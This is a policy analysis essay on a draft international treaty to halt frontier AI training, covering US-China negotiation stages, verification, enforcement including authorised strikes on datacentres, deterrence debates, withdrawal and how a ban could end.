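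Larger gifts could be dangerous. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. Remote access to chips hosted abroad would be safer, because the host could cut off a country that left the treaty. But the draft already lets outsiders rent chips in member countries, which weakens the incentive to join. Exceptions can also weaken it, as when the main nuclear exporters agreed in 2008 to trade with India although it had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

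### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues accept that governments won't sign the full agreement soon, so their Appendix C describes one way to reach it in six stages.

In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They would rule out certain uses and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries would start tracking chips and researching verification. In the second, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before very large training runs. Once a year they would confidentially disclose what their most consequential systems can do, what hardware runs them, and where the data centres are. They would not have to share model weights or algorithms.

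In stage three, they would negotiate the training ban and test ways to monitor chips. The treaty would take effect in stage four. In stage five, researchers would use the halt to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. Stage six would be the safe creation of superintelligence.

With this approach, both governments could start now, and neither would have to trust the other much at first. But nothing would limit training until stage four, and the appendix includes no dates or test for when to move to the next stage. If the first three stages took three years, as the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, computing capacity would grow about 18-fold at its recent rate, and training methods could become 27 times as efficient. Inspectors would then have many more chips to find, and smaller clusters could train advanced AI.

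Scher and colleagues call the stages a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In a note to the September text, MIRI advised against starting with smaller steps because the situation was "already clearly out-of-hand". States could avoid some of the delay by first agreeing to a loose training limit, perhaps just above the largest existing run, and lowering it as verification improved.

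### What a freeze would do to each side

American and Chinese critics both say that a slowdown would help the other country. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that US House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

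In *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"*, a commentary from September 2026, Li Yuhua compared inviting China to join an AI slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. According to a summary by Huxiu, which republished the commentary, if China accepted, American rules on testing and computing could become the international standard and restrict its efforts to catch up, and if it refused, others would blame it for rejecting AI safety.

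Johnson and Li are mostly discussing different scenarios. A pause by the United States alone would let China narrow the American lead, while a joint freeze would tend to preserve it. An American who fears a unilateral pause could reasonably support a joint freeze, but China has much less reason to support one.

Under a treaty, American companies would still have better models than Chinese ones, and neither side could train replacements, although Scher and colleagues say that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI computing capacity at about nine times China's. If both sides could only run existing models, the United States could therefore run far more AI workers in its companies and potentially its armed forces.

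Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down without giving up its main advantage, which is in computing and not in a few months of research. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. This is a serious worry because, if five American companies shared the American total equally, each would have less than twice as much computing power as a single Chinese project. Another objection is that export controls might fail. The MIRI draft would itself let China buy chips by default, so somebody who supports a slowdown for Parrack's reasons might oppose MIRI's treaty.

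Access to the chips that the United States now tries to keep from China could make the treaty acceptable to Beijing. In exchange, China would give up the chance to overtake American models. American negotiators could adjust the offer by agreeing on how many chips China may buy each year.

Chinese officials may distrust the whole idea of arms control with Washington. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Townhall, recounts a conversation between its author and a counterpart in Beijing. The author described how the United States and the Soviet Union had slowly built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

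### Trading a threat for a deal

Two law and philosophy scholars, Goldstein and Salib, have suggested using American leverage more aggressively. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they argued that Chinese progress was a reason to collaborate. By October 2026, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, they also argued that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development unless it agrees to a mutual slowdown.

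A rough calculation shows how this could work. Count winning the race as 1 and losing it as 0. Let $p$ be a country's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, $d$ the chance of a catastrophe, and $c$ how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing:

$$\text{value of racing} = (1-d)\,p - d\,c$$

Suppose a joint freeze is worth 0.10 to China and 0.75 to the United States. Each country should accept the freeze if it values racing less. The numbers below are invented and assume a 10% chance of catastrophe.

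| Situation | Racing is worth, to China | Racing is worth, to the US | Who accepts the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has a 20% chance of winning | 0.18 | 0.72 | Only the United States |
| Throttling cuts China's chance to 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 | Only China |
| No throttling, but both think a catastrophe far worse than losing ($c = 2$) | −0.02 | 0.52 | Both |

In the first row, China refuses a treaty that would keep it in second place, which is the problem Goldstein and Salib describe. Throttling solves that problem, but then the United States would rather keep throttling and win. The trade makes sense for the United States only if throttling also hurts it, for example because American companies lose sales or China retaliates. In the third row, no threat is needed. What the two governments believe about the danger may therefore matter more than how much pressure either can put on the other.

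Other writers that autumn made arguments that bear on Goldstein and Salib's proposal, though not in reply to it. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) compares American fears to those of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Vagle thinks that people who expect the United States to lose the race if it slows down misjudge China's capabilities. If Vagle is right, the threat is credible, but the United States also has less need of a deal before it slows down.

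A threat could also destroy the trust a deal requires. The United States introduced its chip controls to protect its lead and did not offer to lift them in return for a slowdown, so China might expect the controls to continue after it signed. More pressure would also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would gradually weaken the threat.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, prefers to lead by example. An AI company would stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if others did not follow. A government could do the same. Pausing first would show good faith more convincingly than a threat, though Irving acknowledges that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence, and their evidence about whether a pause was working would be ambiguous. A government would also struggle to decide when its rival had failed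 to respond.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, no government had proposed an international limit on the computing used to train AI. The United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks and to warn each other about serious incidents.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue, with the next round due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House did not define an incident. Before the visit, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) had urged both governments to discuss a slowdown. *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) had called a sweeping agreement unlikely but narrower cooperation possible,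 which turned out to be right.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. This opposition is a serious obstacle to either MIRI text, though the administration might accept a two-country council more easily than an agency with 15 votes.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the next meeting, in Shenzhen. The United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they had not committed to slowing development. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident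 channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. The agreement resembles the declarations in the first stage of Appendix C, and the incident channel resembles part of the second stage. But the two governments had not agreed to notify each other of large training runs, which is the second-stage measure closest to a compute limit.

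Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He would presumably be even more reluctant to sign a treaty that restricted research and stopped American companies from training larger models.

The Chinese experts Qi interviewed wanted major economies to coordinate more closely and govern AI openly and inclusively. They also warned that a zero-sum contest could split the global AI supply chain. These views leave room for talks, but such coordination need not include any limit on training.

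American voters are more cautious than their government. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities in every political party said it was too fast. The question was only about speed, though, and someone who thinks AI is developing too fast because they worry about jobs or electricity may not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

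## Enforcement, withdrawal and the end of the ban

Article XI of the MIRI draft treaty sets out a procedure for dealing with suspected breaches. If China believed that Brazil, as a party to the treaty, was hiding 10,000 H100 GPUs in a warehouse, it would notify Brazil, the Director-General and the Executive Council. Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself.

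If the explanation doesn't satisfy China, it can take the matter to the Council. The Council can share what it knows, have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical meetings or order a challenge inspection. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make Brazil give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives an accused state up to ten days to reply. They chose five days because AI advances quickly, and say the deadline may need to be shorter. Those 10,000 chips could pass MIRI's training limit before Brazil had to acknowledge the complaint, although a run the size of Grok 4's would take them far longer.

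The Council itself has no deadline, which is a bigger problem. Because it acts by consensus, the United States could protect Brazil or itself by never agreeing to a finding. Under MIRI's September text, a majority vote would be enough.

Sanctions would probably be too slow to stop a training run that had already started. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran accepted strict limits in 2015. North Korea has been under sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and has carried out five more. By comparison, 100,000 H100s could match Grok 4's training run in 58 days. Sanctions would be more useful as a threat, or against a country that was slowly building its own chip industry.

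### What Article XII permits

Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" without the Council's permission. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them against any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the treaty's main limits.

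The draft requires any action to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council must come first. The attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", and publish what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It can't try to change a government or take territory. The action must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, or once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips.

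The Council reviews each action only afterwards, and the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. The treaty's presumption about unauthorised training runs also weakens the evidence test, because even a company that exceeded the limit by accident would meet the test. Bombing such a company would be disproportionate.

Parties also promise not to treat a justified action as a provocation or retaliate for it. The promise would bind even a party whose own data centre had just been bombed, and it is hard to imagine a government keeping it in that situation.

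An earlier treaty that gave advance permission for intervention turned out badly. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to restore the constitutional order in Cyprus. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there.

Scher and colleagues say that similar agreements usually leave the possibility of force unstated. They prefer to state it, because a clear threat deters better and a written clause can limit how force is used. The second reason holds only if somebody can enforce those limits on the attacker.

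### The argument for being willing to strike

In the TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he defends that position and says the strike should use only conventional weapons.

The argument for a worldwide ban is that a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other. Yudkowsky wants force to work like a good law, with published rules that anyone can follow to avoid being attacked. He rejects violence by individuals, partly because it would achieve nothing. If somebody ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips and carry on.

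Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, the great powers would threaten to destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk. He also thinks that vague warnings can cause wars, and suggests that Hitler misread Britain's diplomatic language about Poland in 1939.

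A rough calculation shows why people disagree so strongly about this. Let $r$ be the chance that the intelligence is right, $p$ the chance that the project would kill everyone if it continued, and $s$ the chance that a strike stops it. Let $q$ be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and $f$ the share of humanity that the war would kill. Striking saves lives on average if:

$$r \times p \times s > q \times f$$

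Suppose the intelligence is 80% reliable, a strike has a 50% chance of working, and a nuclear war would kill half of humanity. Someone certain that the project will kill everyone should then accept up to an 80% chance of nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should accept at most 8%, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should accept at most 0.08%. These numbers are invented, but they show that most of the dispute over airstrikes is about how dangerous the project is.

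### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a related idea in March 2025. They expect that a state close to superintelligence would face sabotage from its rivals, and that fear of this could stop states from trying to build it. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares it with Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal, which assumes that other states can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

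Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states already have a motive to sabotage rivals' AI projects, because a state that controlled superintelligence could dominate the others, and one that lost control of it would endanger them too. They want states to reduce the danger by discussing red lines, agreeing on ways to verify compliance, and using milder forms of sabotage first. Their main red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which AIs design their successors.

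Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, makes several objections:

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war.
- AI will probably improve through many small, uneven steps, with no obvious moment to attack.
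- Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many such dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But a foreign government could detect a blackout in New York much more easily than it could tell whether AIs or people were doing most of the research at an American company, particularly now that both do some of it.

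Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with their critics about timing. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, has argued that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections estimate months to years. Wildeford also criticizes their position in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.

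A treaty solves part of the red-line problem, because inspectors can check the size of a training run or the number of chips in a building. It does much less to make the threat of force credible. Article XII might frighten a small country, but the United States and China would each have good reason to doubt that the other would bomb it.

Sabotage short of bombing may also get harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that nobody knows how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, or whether AI companies and scientists could be legal targets in a war.

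Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect its own by hiding, hardening and dispersing them. This would work against the MIRI draft treaty, which would concentrate chips partly so that other states could disable them.

### Countries that have not joined

A treaty cannot create duties for a country that hasn't agreed to it, so if Pakistan, for example, stayed out, it would have no legal duty to obey MIRI's training limit. The parties could refuse to sell it chips, because each of them controls its own exports, but they couldn't give themselves a right to bomb it. Their promise not to retaliate wouldn't bind Pakistan or its allies outside the treaty.

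The UN Charter bans the use of force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. It also takes priority over other treaties, so Article XII couldn't override it. Even the warnings that make deterrence work might be unlawful, since the Charter bans threats of force too.

The MIRI draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run isn't an attack in any ordinary sense. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. For now, existing precedents don't support that view. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned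 the attack.

Force against a party would be easier to defend, because the party might have consented in advance. For example, members of the African Union have accepted that it may intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Lawyers disagree about what such consent can authorize, especially if the government objects at the time of the intervention.

The safest legal route is through the Security Council. In 2004 it required every country to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, whichever treaties the country had signed. It could similarly impose a training limit on every country and authorise force against violators. But Russia, Britain and France could each veto this, so an American-Chinese treaty would need their support or at least abstention.

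### What force achieved in Iraq and Iran

Yudkowsky has cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent for striking a data centre. The attack destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to build one.

The Gulf War showed that an attacker can be unaware of most of a country's nuclear sites. When the air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty and dismantled the programme. Bombing also interrupted inspections. The UN withdrew its inspectors just before Operation Desert Fox in 1998, and they didn't return until late 2002. A few months later, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because they wrongly believed that it still had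 weapons of mass destruction.

Sabotage and bombing have delayed Iran's nuclear program, but not by much. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

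Force worked better in Syria, where Israel destroyed a reactor in 2007 and Syria never rebuilt it. Syria had depended on North Korean help, whereas Iran could make its own centrifuges. Most countries are more like Syria in this respect, because they can't make AI chips. If inspectors controlled the chip factories, a country that lost 100,000 H100s might need a decade to replace them.

A strike on a data center has to come before the model is finished. Afterwards, somebody could carry the weights away on a hard drive, and the bombs would destroy only the computers that had produced them. The country's researchers would also keep everything they had learned, and the attack would give them a new reason to hide their next project.

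### Leaving with the chips

Under Article XV, a party may leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that time it must also give up or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such strict exit conditions.

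North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it said that it was leaving and that one more day's notice was enough. It kept its reactor and its plutonium, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions that month, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. But the Security Council used its powers under the UN Charter, which the Executive Council in MIRI's proposed treaty would not have.

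A state that kept its AI chips could move much faster than North Korea did. With 100,000 H100s, it could give twelve months' notice, expel the inspectors and finish a training run the size of Grok 4's about ten months before its withdrawal took effect. The notice period therefore helps only if the state cooperates or others are ready to stop it by force.

If the United States left, it would have to surrender or disable more AI chips than any other country has, and Article XII would be the only way to make it do so. The draft doesn't explain how a two-member council would work after one member left. Withdrawal is a realistic possibility, since American presidents have left arms control treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A 30-year halt would have to survive seven or eight presidential elections.

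Scher and colleagues suggest some technical safeguards against withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips. This would make leaving the treaty much less attractive, but a government could also use the switch in an unrelated crisis, and hackers might find it. A safer option is a chip that needs regular approval from several countries to keep working. If a state left, the others would stop approving its chips. However, this would cover only new chips, and their owner might eventually find a way around the approval requirement.

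### How the ban would end

The MIRI draft has no end date, and its articles contain no test for lifting the ban. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest four possible conditions:

- alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years;
- there is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI;
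- a globally monitored project would develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues say the details are open to debate, and they don't specify who would decide whether the world had met the conditions.

The first two conditions are especially difficult to meet. If the hardest alignment problems appear only in very advanced AI, as Scher and colleagues expect, years of success with today's models would be weak evidence about superintelligence. States might have to raise the training limit in small steps and test the models at each one, so that they could stop if something went wrong. If they tripled the limit every year, it would take nearly six years to get from $10^{24}$ FLOP to the size of Grok 4's training run.

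Governments could instead agree on a fixed term. Plan A would pause AI for five years, and *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A deadline would reassure people who fear a permanent ban, but everyone would also know when to be ready to race. Critics of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar complaint about limits that expired after 10 or 15 years.

Scher and colleagues prefer a treaty with no end date and a review every three years, because nobody knows how long alignment will take. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. They say their agreement leaves leaders free to settle for a shorter halt later. A review could end the ban only if the United States and China both agreed, so whichever country was behind could refuse until it had caught up.

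The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. As a compromise, an AI treaty could require a similar decision after ten years and keep the limits in place until governments agreed on what should replace them.

### Too fragile, or too permanent

Even a small yearly risk that the treaty collapses adds up over a long halt. If that risk is $p$ each year, the chance of collapse within $n$ years is $1 - (1 - p)^n$.

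| Chance of collapse each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |

The risk would probably rise over time as better methods let smaller clusters train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

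If the treaty collapsed, years of accumulated algorithmic progress could be put to use at once. Even if the research ban halved the pace of improvement, a training run with as much compute as Grok 4's would, after ten years, match one with 243 times that compute at the start of the ban. Supporters can answer that a halt that fails after ten years still gives researchers ten more years to work on alignment. That is a good reply if they make real progress in that time and the collapse doesn't start a more desperate race than the one the treaty stopped.

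Other critics fear that the ban would never end. Officials would be blamed for a disaster but not for a cure that went undiscovered because of the ban, so they might always ask for more evidence before lifting it. The ban on commercial whaling followed this pattern. The International Whaling Commission voted for it in 1982 and planned to review it by 1990. In 1994 the commission accepted a scientific method for setting safe catch limits, but it has never lifted the ban, which would take a three-quarters majority. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

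AI is worth far more than whale meat, so governments would face much stronger pressure to end a ban on it. This makes a permanent halt less likely, but it also raises the chance that some country will lose patience and leave, as Japan did. The other whaling nations could tolerate Japan's departure, but MIRI's treaty might not survive if a single country left and kept its chips.
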